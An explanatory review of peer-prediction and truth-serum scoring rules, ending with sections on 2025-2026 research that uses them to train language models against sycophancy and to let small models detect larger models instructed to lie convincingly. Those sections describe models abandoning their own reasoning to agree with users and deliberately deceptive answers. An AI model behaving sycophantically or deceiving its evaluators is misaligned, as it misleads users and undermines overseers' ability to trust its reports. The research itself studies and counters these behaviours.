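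Gao and colleagues prove that, for all the applicable peer-prediction rules they knew of, the centre needs more checks if it uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays than if it gives a fixed reward for them. Suppose reading an essay takes effort worth 0.03 points to a student, the assistant is always right, and agreeing with the assistant earns 1 point. A careful student agrees 80 per cent of the time, and one who grades by length agrees 50 per cent of the time. With a fixed reward for unchecked essays, the assistant needs to check just over 10 per cent of essays. If the centre instead rewards unchecked essays by the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, students who all grade by length earn 0.32 points more on each of them than honest students do, before subtracting the effort of reading. The assistant would then have to check more than 56 per cent of essays to make honesty more rewarding than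 grading by length.

Another proposal, which Gao and colleagues credit to de Alfaro and others, arranges students in a tree. Assistants check the students at the top, and students at each lower level are compared with those directly above them. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the students at the top have a strong enough incentive and everyone knows her own level.

These remedies suit peer grading, where an assistant can read an essay herself, but they don't help the drug regulator, who has no trusted expert to compare with. Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that even where checks are possible, random checks waste a lot of effort when there are many tasks.

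### Do people coordinate?

Xi Alice Gao and co-authors tested peer prediction in an online experiment in 2014. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Niklas Lehmann's 2024 review of more than 25 rules, describes the experiment. Workers on the task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk played repeated rounds in which each received one of two signals and reported one of two labels. The researchers showed them the payoffs for all four possible outcomes but did not explain the mathematics. They paid a control group a fixed amount each round.

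The workers paid by the rule soon began to coordinate on false reports that earned more. The control group reported more truthfully, although its members had no financial reason to. This is not surprising, because the game had two labels and asked for no predictions. Jurca and Faltings's proof shows that some uninformative equilibrium must then pay more than honesty, and the workers had many rounds to find it. Honesty also took no effort, since they only had to pass on the signal they received. Fixed pay looks best under those conditions, but it gives people no reason to do work that takes effort, such as reading a drug file.

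Shnayder and colleagues contrast this result with a 2014 experiment by Faltings and others, in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem. They note that participants in that study could choose from many labels, which made it harder to settle on one. They also cite simulations of people who gradually learn which strategies have higher payoffs. In these, honesty was much more stable under rules that made it the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

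Radanovic and colleagues tried a version of the Peer Truth Serum for peer grading in a real class, and Timko and others used a related rule in a 2023 study to collect online workers' answers about themselves. In both studies, one group received an explanation of the rule's basic features. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reports that both found a small but statistically significant improvement in data quality.

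People may also have outside reasons to lie. Reshmaan Hussam, Natalia Rigol and Benjamin Roth studied this in India for *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (2022). They gave cash grants to randomly chosen owners of very small businesses, and asked other local owners which of their peers would make the best use of the money. The average return on the grants was 9.4 per cent a month, and an estimated 24 to 30 per cent for owners whom their peers placed in the top third, so the peers knew something useful. But they distorted their answers when those answers could affect who received money. Payments based on the robust version of the truth serum helped reduce the distortion.

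### Is it the formula, or being told that honesty pays?

Most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum do not explain it to respondents. Prelec suggested that researchers could instead assure respondents that honest answers would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it tests whether people believe the assurance. The researchers could get the same effect without calculating any scores.

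The assurance often works. Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items they recognised on a list of names and terms, some of which were invented. People who received the assurance claimed to recognise fewer items than people on a flat fee, and were better at spotting the invented ones. A bonus for every item claimed led people without the assurance to claim many more invented items, but had almost no such effect on people who received the assurance.

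In another of their experiments, people who had to donate real money gave 44 per cent of their earnings. People who only had to say what they would give named 77 per cent, or 47 per cent if they were given the assurance. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when they asked students to vote on donating money to a public good. Forty per cent voted for a real donation, 81 per cent for a hypothetical one, and 66 per cent for a hypothetical one with the assurance. The assurance removed 30 of the 33 percentage points of exaggeration in the first study, but only 15 of 41 in the second. There, it worked no better than warning people about the tendency to exaggerate, and it affected only women and inexperienced participants.

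Shaw, Chen and Horton (2011) asked ordinary people to judge the quality of content under several payment schemes. The assurance produced more accurate answers than a proper scoring rule did, and the difference was highly significant. Lehmann again attributes the result to the assurance rather than the serum's formula.

In a large online experiment by Frank and others (2017), participants flipped coins or rolled dice and reported the results, and the researchers paid more for heads and for high numbers. Participants who received the assurance exaggerated less. Showing them their scores after each report added little. The assurance helped even though no formula that compares peers' reports could have made honesty strictly best, because one person's coin flip reveals nothing about another's and stochastic relevance therefore fails.

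The assurance does not always change answers. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages, and found no difference between those who received the assurance and those paid a flat fee. When the researchers preselected an answer, people who received the assurance were slightly less likely to keep it. In Schoenegger (2023), the assurance changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

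For sensitive questions, researchers usually cannot tell whether the Bayesian truth serum makes answers more truthful. John and others (2012) asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research methods, and those who read that the serum "rewards truthful answers" admitted to slightly more. But the serum rewards honesty only if the other respondents are honest, and the researchers did not tell respondents this. They evidently expected some people to lie, because they also asked what share of the colleagues who had used such methods would admit it. Lehmann therefore considers the assurance potentially deceptive, and warns that people may stop trusting it if researchers use it too often.

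One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments provides some evidence about the formula itself. They showed participants their scores after each question but did not assure them that honesty would score best. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the scores. Lehmann calls this weak evidence.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) ran a clearer test with a variant of the Bayesian market, in which people buy or sell an asset whose value is the share of participants who choose to buy. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could first draw a marble from the true box if they did an extra, unpaid task. The researchers explained the payments in full but gave no hint that honesty was best. People in the market group did the extra task significantly more often than people on a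 flat fee, though less often than people who could bet directly on the right box. Those who did the task also guessed more accurately. The market payments therefore led people to gather better information without any assurance that honesty paid best, although the experiment used a simple rule with only two possible answers.

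## Scoring the probability of the event itself

The rules described so far help a regulator learn what each expert found, but he mainly wants to know whether the drug is safe. Under the truth serums, an expert with favourable evidence predicts how likely a colleague is to report favourable evidence too (43.3 per cent), but never states how likely the drug is to be safe (83 per cent).

The regulator can't convert an expert's prediction about her colleagues into her probability that the drug is safe without knowing the prior. Suppose that only 30 per cent of drugs were safe, and that favourable, mixed and unfavourable evidence had probabilities 0.606, 0.326 and 0.068 for a safe drug and 0.169, 0.217 and 0.614 for a harmful one. Every expert would then make the same prediction about her colleagues as before, but an expert with favourable evidence would be only 61 per cent sure that the drug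 was safe.

The regulator could ask each expert for the probability of safety and pay her for being close to a colleague's answer. But an expert with favourable evidence expects an honest colleague to say 59 per cent on average, because the colleague may have less favourable evidence. She therefore reports 59 instead of her own estimate of 83. If her colleagues reason the same way, she should report 53, and repeating this reasoning leads everyone to report the prior of 50 per cent, which gives the regulator no new information. A scoring rule for the probability of the event itself has to remove this incentive to move towards the prior.

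### Correcting for an unreliable reference

Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, begin with an easier problem. Suppose the regulator has an unreliable test for each drug. It says "harmful" for a fraction a of the safe drugs and "safe" for a fraction b of the harmful ones, and he knows both error rates. An expert states a probability y that the drug is safe. Write R(y, 1) for the ordinary quadratic score she would get if the drug were known to be safe, and R(y, 0) for the score if it were known to be harmful. The regulator pays her

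C(y, 1) = [(1 − b) R(y, 1) − a R(y, 0)] / (1 − a − b) if the test says "safe", and

C(y, 0) = [(1 − a) R(y, 0) − b R(y, 1)] / (1 − a − b) if it says "harmful".

If the drug really is safe, the test says so with probability 1 − a, and her expected payment is (1 − a) C(y, 1) + a C(y, 0). The two terms in R(y, 0) cancel. The terms in R(y, 1) add up to

[(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] R(y, 1) / (1 − a − b) = R(y, 1),

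because (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab equals 1 − a − b. The same steps give R(y, 0) if the drug is harmful. So whatever the truth is, she expects exactly the score she would have received if the regulator had known it, and her best report is her honest probability. The argument works for any strictly proper rule. It requires that the test's errors have nothing to do with her own evidence once the drug's state is fixed, and that a + b is not 1, since a test with a + b = 1 says "safe" equally often for both kinds of drug.

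The regulator has no such test, so Liu and colleagues build one from the other experts' reports. The centre randomly picks another expert who judged the same drug and draws the answer "safe" with the probability she stated.

Suppose the regulator has many drugs to assess and 60 per cent of them are safe. Favourable evidence makes an expert 88 per cent sure that a drug is safe. If her colleagues are honest, the drawn answer is "safe" for 70.9 per cent of the safe drugs and 43.7 per cent of the harmful ones, so a is 0.291 and b is 0.437. If the regulator scored her against this answer without the correction, her best report would be 68 per cent. With the correction, an honest report of 88 per cent scores 3.61 when the drawn answer is "safe" and −2.01 when it is "harmful". Averaged over the draws, she scores 1.97 for a safe drug and 0.44 for a harmful one, the same as if the regulator had known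 the truth.

Her payment is noisier because the regulator can't check the answer. Its standard deviation for one drug is 2.63, compared with 0.49 if he could, so he would need about 28 times as many drugs to measure her accuracy equally well.

### Learning the error rates from agreement

The regulator still has to find a and b, and he can do it by counting how often colleagues agree. Let p be the share of drugs that are safe, and let u = 1 − a and v = b be the chances that a drawn answer is "safe" for a safe and a harmful drug. He draws answers from three different colleagues for each drug and records how often one of them, two of them and all three say "safe". With enough drugs and colleagues, these frequencies are

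p u + (1 − p) v = 0.6000,

p u² + (1 − p) v² = 0.3778, and

p u³ + (1 − p) v³ = 0.2470.

The squares and cubes appear because the colleagues' errors are independent for a drug of a given kind. The equations have two solutions. In one, 60 per cent of the drugs are safe and the experts are honest. In the other, 40 per cent are safe and everyone states the opposite of what she believes. To choose between them, the regulator has to know whether safe or unsafe drugs are more common, but not by how much. If exactly half the drugs are safe, as in the original example, he can't tell the solutions apart this way. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, suggest adding some questions with known answers so that the two outcomes are no longer equally common.

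The regulator also needs data on many drugs. Two unrelated draws would both be "safe" for 36 per cent of them, so he can learn about accuracy only from the gap between 0.3778 and 0.36. With 100 drugs and one pair of draws for each, the sampling error in that gap is at least 0.024, which is larger than the gap. Better-informed experts would widen the gap, and more experts per drug would reduce the error. Questions with more than two outcomes need even more data. With c outcomes there are c² − 1 unknowns, and the regulator must know the order of the outcomes from most to least common.

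In return, the guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that honesty is an expert's best strategy whatever the other experts do, as long as each person treats all the questions alike. The error rates come from the other experts' reports, so they reflect lies as well as mistakes, and the correction removes the effect of both. If those reports carry no information, a + b equals 1 and the score is zero. The proof assumes unlimited numbers of questions and people, but it extends to large finite numbers if experts choose their forecasts from a fixed list, such as whole percentages.

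Liu and Chen prove that the condition about treating questions alike is necessary. If colleagues may follow a different plan for each question, their plans can produce any set of reports. Once an expert knows what the reference will be, she does best to match it.

### Tests on forecasts with known answers

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 14 collections of human forecasts. Seven came from two large geopolitical forecasting projects, the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The other seven came from MIT researchers, who had asked smaller groups about topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. Because the answers were already known, Liu and colleagues could compare each person's score, calculated from the other people's reports alone, with that person's true score.

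The correlation between the peer-based and true scores was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 collections, whether measured with the Brier score, the logarithmic score or a score based on ranking. The peer-based scores tended to be about 20 per cent too low. Of the people the rule placed in the top tenth by Brier score, 40 per cent belonged there, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

Most of these collections had far more forecasts per question than a regulator could expect to get. When Liu and colleagues kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlation still exceeded 0.5 in more than half the collections. But the rule's advantage over other rules shrank, and a simpler rule reached very high correlations in more collections than it did. The simpler rule scores everyone against the average forecast after moving it further from 50 per cent, so that an average of 70 per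 cent becomes 84 per cent.

Scores of this kind can also improve a combined forecast. Wang and colleagues ranked forecasters by a peer-based score, kept the top tenth for each question (or the top ten people, if that was more), and averaged only their forecasts. Across 14 datasets, this beat four existing ways of combining forecasts. The choice among five peer-based scores made no significant difference.

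These studies show that comparing forecasts with one another can identify many of the better forecasters. They don't test whether the rules encourage honesty, because the forecasters weren't paid according to these rules when they made their forecasts.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The correction can still work when a majority is wrong about a whole class of questions, as long as each person's mistakes within that class are independent of the others'. In one of the MIT studies of art prices, people misclassified 61 per cent of the works in one price class. Liu and Chen estimated that error rate from agreement alone and got 57 per cent.

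The estimates were worse for general-knowledge questions, at 35 and 31 per cent when the true error rates were 49 and 45. For judging skin lesions, the estimates were 13 and 29 per cent and the true rates were 29 and 43. This may be because people found the same questions misleading. Agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a right one, so it makes a group seem more accurate than it is.

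To see how this affects incentives, suppose every expert relies on the same animal study for each drug. The study is right nine times in ten, whichever way it comes out, so they all say 90 per cent or 10 per cent. A drawn answer is then wrong for 18 per cent of the drugs, but the regulator calculates an error rate of 10 per cent because he has estimated how well the reports match the study. An expert would now gain 0.02 by announcing certainty instead of an honest 90 per cent. An expert who finds a flaw in a favourable study and says 20 per cent would expect a score of 0.72, while her colleagues would expect 1.98, even if the drug turns out to be harmful.

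Liu and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the experts' signals are independent given the truth. They point out that no rule can work without access to the truth if forecasters share some other information they can coordinate on. The same problem arose with the students who graded essays by length.

### Paying against a later forecaster

The method of Liu and colleagues needs many similar questions, but *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a rule that works for a single question. An ordinary prediction market pays people for moving a public forecast closer to what eventually happens. The proposed rule uses the market's last forecast in place of the outcome.

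1. People arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states a probability for the event.
2. After every forecast, the centre closes the market with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k people receive a flat fee.
4. The centre pays everyone else for improving on the forecast just before hers, as judged by the final forecast.

If the final forecast gives the event probability r, and a forecaster moved the market from m to y, she earns

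r log(y/m) + (1 − r) log((1 − y)/(1 − m)).

Suppose the market on the drug opens at 50 per cent and the first expert has favourable evidence, so she moves it to 83 per cent. If it closes at 95 per cent, she earns 0.43. If it closes at 30 per cent, she loses 0.62.

The final forecaster has seen the expert's report, so the expert no longer needs to shade it towards the prior. If a later forecaster believes an honest report and updates on it, the expected later forecast equals the expert's own probability. But the expert can try to mislead the reference forecaster, whose forecast determines her pay. She earns more when both forecasts are confident, so if her evidence is weak, she may want to exaggerate to make the reference forecast more confident too. Suppose the first expert found mixed evidence and the second expert is the reference. The first expert expects to earn 0.020 if she honestly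 reports 60 per cent and 0.175 if she claims 83 per cent.

This is why the last k people get a flat fee. Everyone whom the centre scores has at least k forecasts after hers, and the evidence in those forecasts washes out the effect of a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues bound how far a forecaster's expectation of the final forecast can lie from her own belief. The bound depends on the smallest probability of any signal, η, and on the overlap between the two lists of signal probabilities, B = Σ √(f(s | safe) f(s | harmful)):

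¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] Bᵏ.

In the drug example, η is 0.1 and B is 0.843, so the bound is 0.40 with ten later experts and 0.009 with 32. A similar formula, which also accounts for how much the signals differ, gives the number of later experts needed to make honesty strictly best, which here is also 32. This number is conservative because it has to cover every forecast the market might show. Five later experts would be enough for the expert who opens the market at 50 per cent.

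With k this large, honest reporting by everyone is a strict *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, meaning that no forecaster can gain by misreporting after any sequence of earlier forecasts, given what she can infer from them. The theorem relies on the standard model's assumptions and also requires different signals to lead to different probabilities for the event itself. Srinivasan and colleagues note that ordinary prediction markets need the same assumptions for their guarantees, and they add only a limit on how weak or strong any person's signal can be. Everyone repeating the same forecast is also an equilibrium, but an unattractive one, because the score pays nothing to anyone after the first person.

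Each forecaster is paid according to how much they improve on the previous forecast, so the payments add up to the improvement of the last scored forecast over the opening one. If the market opens at 50 per cent, the total, excluding flat fees, is at most log 2, or 0.69, however many people take part.

The larger problem is the number of people the market needs. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest closing the market with probability 1/(T + k) after each forecast, where T is the number of scored forecasters the centre wants. With T = 10 and k = 32, the market has 42 experts on average, and each has a 54 per cent chance of getting only the flat fee. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the regulator would need about 300 experts on average. He could avoid this if he had k trusted people to put last. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments with the market but call for them.

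A shared error is more harmful here than in a one-off survey, because forecasters build on one another. Suppose five experts have all read the same study with mixed results, and each treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence. They move the market from 50 per cent to 60, then 69, and eventually 88, although the study justifies only 60. Each of them profits if the final forecaster makes the same mistake. Someone who notices the double counting can move the market from 88 back to 60, but later forecasters see only her number and not her reasons, and she loses money if the market closes at 88 or higher.

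### Asking skilled forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal scoring* does not use the corrections and relies instead on selecting good forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median forecast. They want to use the method for questions that a market could never settle, such as how many lives a policy would save.

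Conditional forecasts are a poor way to estimate a policy's effect. Suppose forecasters predict how many people will die in a pandemic if the government requires masks and if it does not. A government is more likely to require masks when the pandemic is severe, so even someone who thinks masks work may predict more deaths with the requirement than without it. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody will observe that outcome, but another team can forecast it.

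The argument for the method, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* puts it, is that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the natural one to coordinate on. Karger and colleagues accept that forecasters could coordinate on other answers. In their example, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that serious modelling leads to the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

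They also give a model in which a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and her best forecast matches her own evidence. But the model assumes that nobody has any idea of the answer before looking at the evidence. With an ordinary prior, forecasters again shift their forecasts towards it. Suppose the evidence should move a forecaster 80 per cent of the way from the prior to what she has found. If she and everyone else care equally about the truth and the prize, they move only 67 per cent of the way. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, they move 29 per cent. A larger prize may encourage more effort, as Karger and colleagues argue, but it also gives people more reason to stay close to the prior.

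Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article should ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams find most information. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the article, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that all of them miss it. That helps only if the person who finds it convinces her teammates, because one forecast barely moves a median.

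### An experiment with reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 with ten questions that would resolve within the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for being among the five closest to the real outcomes. Those in the second could win the same prize for being closest to the predictions of a panel of "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in an earlier US government tournament. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random. Participants gave a best guess for each question and four other points describing their uncertainty.

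The table gives median errors on a scale where the control group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error of all five points | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

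People under reciprocal scoring made best guesses that were about as accurate as those of people scored against outcomes (p = 0.40) and clearly more accurate than the control group's. On all five points combined, they did somewhat worse than people scored against outcomes (p = 0.03) but still better than the control group.

So the prospect of matching an expert panel made ordinary people take more care. But the experiment did not test the hard part of the method, where two teams predict only each other and their answers can slide towards the prior. The superforecasters' prizes depended on the real outcomes, so they had no reason to guess what anyone else would say. This kept the participants' answers from sliding, because they were predicting people who were trying to get the real outcomes right.

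Karger and colleagues used two such teams in a second study, with a dozen proven forecasters in each. The teams forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The differences ranked the policies by predicted lives saved. Karger and colleagues report that the forecasts converged and that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the rule rewards convergence.

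If both teams share an error, reciprocal scoring rewards it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent but thinks the other team will say 3. She scores best by saying 3, and if the other team's forecasters reason the same way, nobody reports 10. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have been well calibrated on a wide range of questions, so assuming they are biased is a poor strategy.

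That answer is weakest for long-range questions, where the method is most needed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, including threats to human survival, and asking forecasters to predict which questions and explanations their peers will find most useful. They concede that the gains in information may be modest and limited to a planning horizon of one to five years, but argue that even this could save a great many lives. A forecaster's track record comes from questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, so it shows little about whether she and her peers are making the same mistake about the next hundred years.

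## Language models as respondents, 2025 and 2026

Many of these rules need more respondents than a regulator can easily find. A language model can supply them cheaply, because it chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. The rules are also useful to developers, who train models by rewarding good answers. When nobody can check the answers, developers often reward those that human raters prefer, which encourages *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Mytsyk and colleagues use Prelec's score as the reward instead, so their training needs neither correct answers nor human ratings.

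### One model's answers as a group

The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, and the prompt always includes the same remark from a user who has an opinion about it. Each sample contains an answer, which serves as its label, and a percentage, which serves as its prediction. Prelec's formula scores every sample against the whole group. A training method called group relative policy optimisation then adjusts the model so that samples with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

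The equilibrium analysis still matters even though a language model's sampled answers are neither planned nor motivated by money, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If a rule scored false answers higher, training with it would teach the model to give them.

A sample's signal is the answer its own reasoning reaches, before any pull towards the user's opinion. A sycophantic sample reports the user's opinion instead. Mytsyk and colleagues often saw samples whose reasoning supported one answer but whose last line gave the opposite one. The hidden state, which was the drug's safety in the earlier example, is now the share of samples whose reasoning reaches each answer. The most common of these answers may be wrong.

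The common prior requires almost no further assumption, since all 64 samples use the same model and the same prompt. Stochastic relevance means that one sample's answer is evidence about the others' answers. Suppose that on half of all questions 90 per cent of samples answer "true", that on the other half only 10 per cent do, and that a sample's only evidence about which kind of question it has is its own answer. A sample that answers "true" should then predict 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent "true" answers, and one that answers "false" should predict 18 per cent. If the model could predict its share of "true" answers exactly, say 70 per cent, every sample would predict 70 per cent whatever its own answer, and stochastic relevance would fail. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen, because a model can only partly predict its own behaviour.

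With these numbers and a large honest group, the information scores are as follows.

| Share of samples that reach "true" | Score for answering "true" | Score for answering "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.245 | −0.739 |
| 10 per cent | −0.739 | 0.245 |

Now suppose the user always insists on "false". A sample that always repeats that answer averages −0.247 over the two kinds of question, while an honest sample averages 0.146. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that the honest answer has the higher expected score in general, if the group is large enough.

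The result holds on average over questions but can fail on a particular one. When 90 per cent of samples reach "false" anyway, always agreeing with the user scores 0.245 and answering honestly scores 0.146. Mytsyk and colleagues consider this the least harmful case for the rule to fail in, because the user's answer already matches the model's usual one.

The proof also covers groups in which some samples are sycophantic, but only if the predictions take this into account. Suppose 90 per cent of samples reach "true" but half of all samples give in to the user, so 55 per cent answer "false". If the predictions still assume an honest group, "false" is more common than predicted and scores 0.97, while "true" scores −0.45. Training would then make the model more sycophantic. If the predictions allow for the half that give in, "false" scores −0.11 and "true" scores 0.24. The prediction score pushes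 the predictions towards accuracy, so Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise early in training and fall later. They saw this in four of the five versions of the score tried on their main model.

The proof shows that honest answers score higher, but not that training reduces sycophancy. If all 64 samples give the user's answer and predict it with certainty, they all score zero, and the model stops changing because the scores don't differ. A model that reversed every answer would score as well as an honest one, so the method relies on starting with a model that is mostly honest.

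### Results under pressure

For the main experiment, Mytsyk and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write 1,000 true-or-false questions on subjects from mathematics to common myths. They used 800 for training, 100 to decide when to stop training, and 100 for the final test. In the test, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered each question once with the user's remark and once without it. It changed its answer on 23 per cent of the questions before training and 4 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent with the remark and fell by two percentage points without it.

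They then repeated the training with other rewards. The table gives the changes from the same starting point, in percentage points.

| Reward | Answers changed under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Prelec's full score | −19.0 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24.5 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18.0 | +17 |
| Robust rule for two labels | +11.3 | −13 |
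| Robust rule with a fixed budget | +0.2 | −5 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |

Prelec's score reduced sycophancy about as much as rewarding correct answers did, without using the correct answers. When Mytsyk and colleagues left the predictions unscored, the model began giving the same answer to nearly every question, and its accuracy during training fell to about 50 per cent. With the prompt used in training, this looked like a reduction in sycophancy, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it. The count of changed answers is therefore only meaningful alongside accuracy.

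The prediction score worked surprisingly well alone, given that it doesn't directly reward one answer over the other. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two reasons but test neither. The prompt describes a reward for surprisingly common answers, which might discourage the model from agreeing with the user even when the actual reward doesn't depend on the answer. Samples that give the majority answer may also predict the group better, so rewarding good predictions could indirectly reward that answer.

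The results were weaker on other models. The middle column of the next table shows results from the same test as before. The last column shows the change in the average number of turns before the model first abandons its position, in conversations where the user pushes back for five turns.

| Model | Change in answers changed (points) | Change in turns held |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | −19.0 | +0.79 |
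| Phi-3-mini, 4 billion | −9.2 | +1.04 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +0.7 | +0.28 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | +2.0 | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | +3.0 | +0.62 |

In the middle column, only SmolLM3's result is statistically significant. In the last column, the improvements for SmolLM3, Phi-3 and Gemma are significant. Some models had less room to improve. Qwen3, for example, changed only 10 per cent of its answers before training. Phi-3 collapsed into giving a single answer late in training, so Mytsyk and colleagues used the correct answers to pick an earlier version, although the method is supposed to work without them.

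The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write 64 answers for every question. Training SmolLM3 on artificial examples with known correct answers took about one eightieth as much computation, and afterwards the model changed only 1 per cent of its answers.

### Why the rule with the better guarantee failed

The robust rule of Witkowski and Parkes makes honesty a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more. Prelec's guarantee for labels requires a large group, and the Peer Truth Serum requires published frequencies close to the prior. However, neither version of the robust rule significantly reduced sycophancy, and the plain version increased it in the ordinary test.

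Mytsyk and colleagues think the difference comes from how the rules treat rare answers. Prelec's score rewards an answer more when the group predicted it would be rare, and the Peer Truth Serum rewards it more when it was rare among past answers. The robust rule gives no such bonus, so samples still score well for matching one another if the whole group drifts towards the user's opinion. On this view, training needs honest answers to score higher than sycophantic ones in the same group, but it doesn't need honesty to be an equilibrium.

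Noise in the reward could also explain the results, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge. The robust rule scores each sample using one reference and one peer, while Prelec's score uses all 64 samples. In the example above, when 90 per cent of samples reach "true" and all are honest, the robust rule scores "true" only 0.10 higher than "false" on average. The score for "true" has a standard deviation of 0.30, because it depends on which reference and peer are drawn. Prelec's information score is the same for every sample with the same answer, and the gap between the two answers is 0.98.

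This explanation can still hold for the Peer Truth Serum, which also compares each sample with a single peer, because its incentive can be much stronger. If the published frequencies start at one half each, "true" earns 1.6 more than "false" on average in the same case, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The experiments can't settle the question. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with another random seed. Their significance tests account for chance in the 100 test questions but not in training. The prediction score also succeeded on its own, which casts some doubt on the idea that a premium on rare answers is what matters. In addition, the prompt calls for the percentage of people who would answer "true", but the score compares the model's prediction with its own samples.

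Mytsyk and colleagues did not run the divergence-based rule of 2014. It penalises the kind of inconsistency that arises when a sample gives in to the user but keeps its honest prediction. In the example, such a sample answers "false" but predicts 82 per cent "true", while an honest "false" sample predicts 18 per cent. The squared distance between the two predictions is 0.82, so the centre could detect the mismatch even with a generous threshold. But the rule also penalises the honest sample in the pair. If sycophantic samples give most of the "false" answers, an honest "false" sample is more likely to be penalised than a sycophantic one. The rule would also fail if the model predicted much the same percentage whichever answer it gave.

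### Paying for answers that help predict other answers

True-or-false questions are convenient because two samples either match or don't. Qiu and colleagues score whole written answers, including the reasoning, by adapting the three-person rule of Schoenebeck and Yu. Here the participants and the forecasters are all language models, and a participant earns the amount by which its answer improves the forecasts of the other answers. If A_s is the answer of participant s and P_j is the probability given by forecaster j, the participant's score is

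S_s = Σ [log P_j(A_t | A_s) − log P_j(A_t)],

where the sum runs over the other participants t and the forecasters j.

The forecaster reads three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question, with or without participant s's answer. The software extracts the probability that the forecaster gives to each successive word of the answer participant t actually wrote, so the forecaster doesn't have to state any probabilities. The answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final result does.

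Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, but the answer is four, because going round the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to foresee the answer four. (The puzzle appeared in an American college entrance test in 1982, and the people who set it got it wrong.)

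A participant's signal is the answer it would honestly give, and the common prior is a shared belief about how all participants' honest answers are related. Assuming a common prior, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. The proof uses the familiar result that processing a signal cannot add information. It does not assume stochastic relevance, so other reports may score as well as honest ones.

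To test the score as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the only forecaster was a 135-million-parameter model. Training recovered less when a 7-billion-parameter model graded the answers directly. The score had little effect on ordinary Llama, so it seems better at undoing deception than at improving an honest model.

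### Can a weak model detect a strong liar?

Another set of tests compared honest participants with copies instructed to give convincing false answers. Direct grading was worse than random guessing when the liar was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the forecaster, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

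Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the forecaster to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from a witness, so honest and lying witnesses look much alike. A misleading statement does much more harm to the predictions of a juror who can't solve the case alone and has to rely on the witness.

The pattern isn't regular, though. When the participants were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, the honest model scored higher on 80 per cent of questions with a forecaster of half a billion parameters, 44 per cent (worse than chance) with one of 3 billion, and 74 per cent with one of 7 billion.

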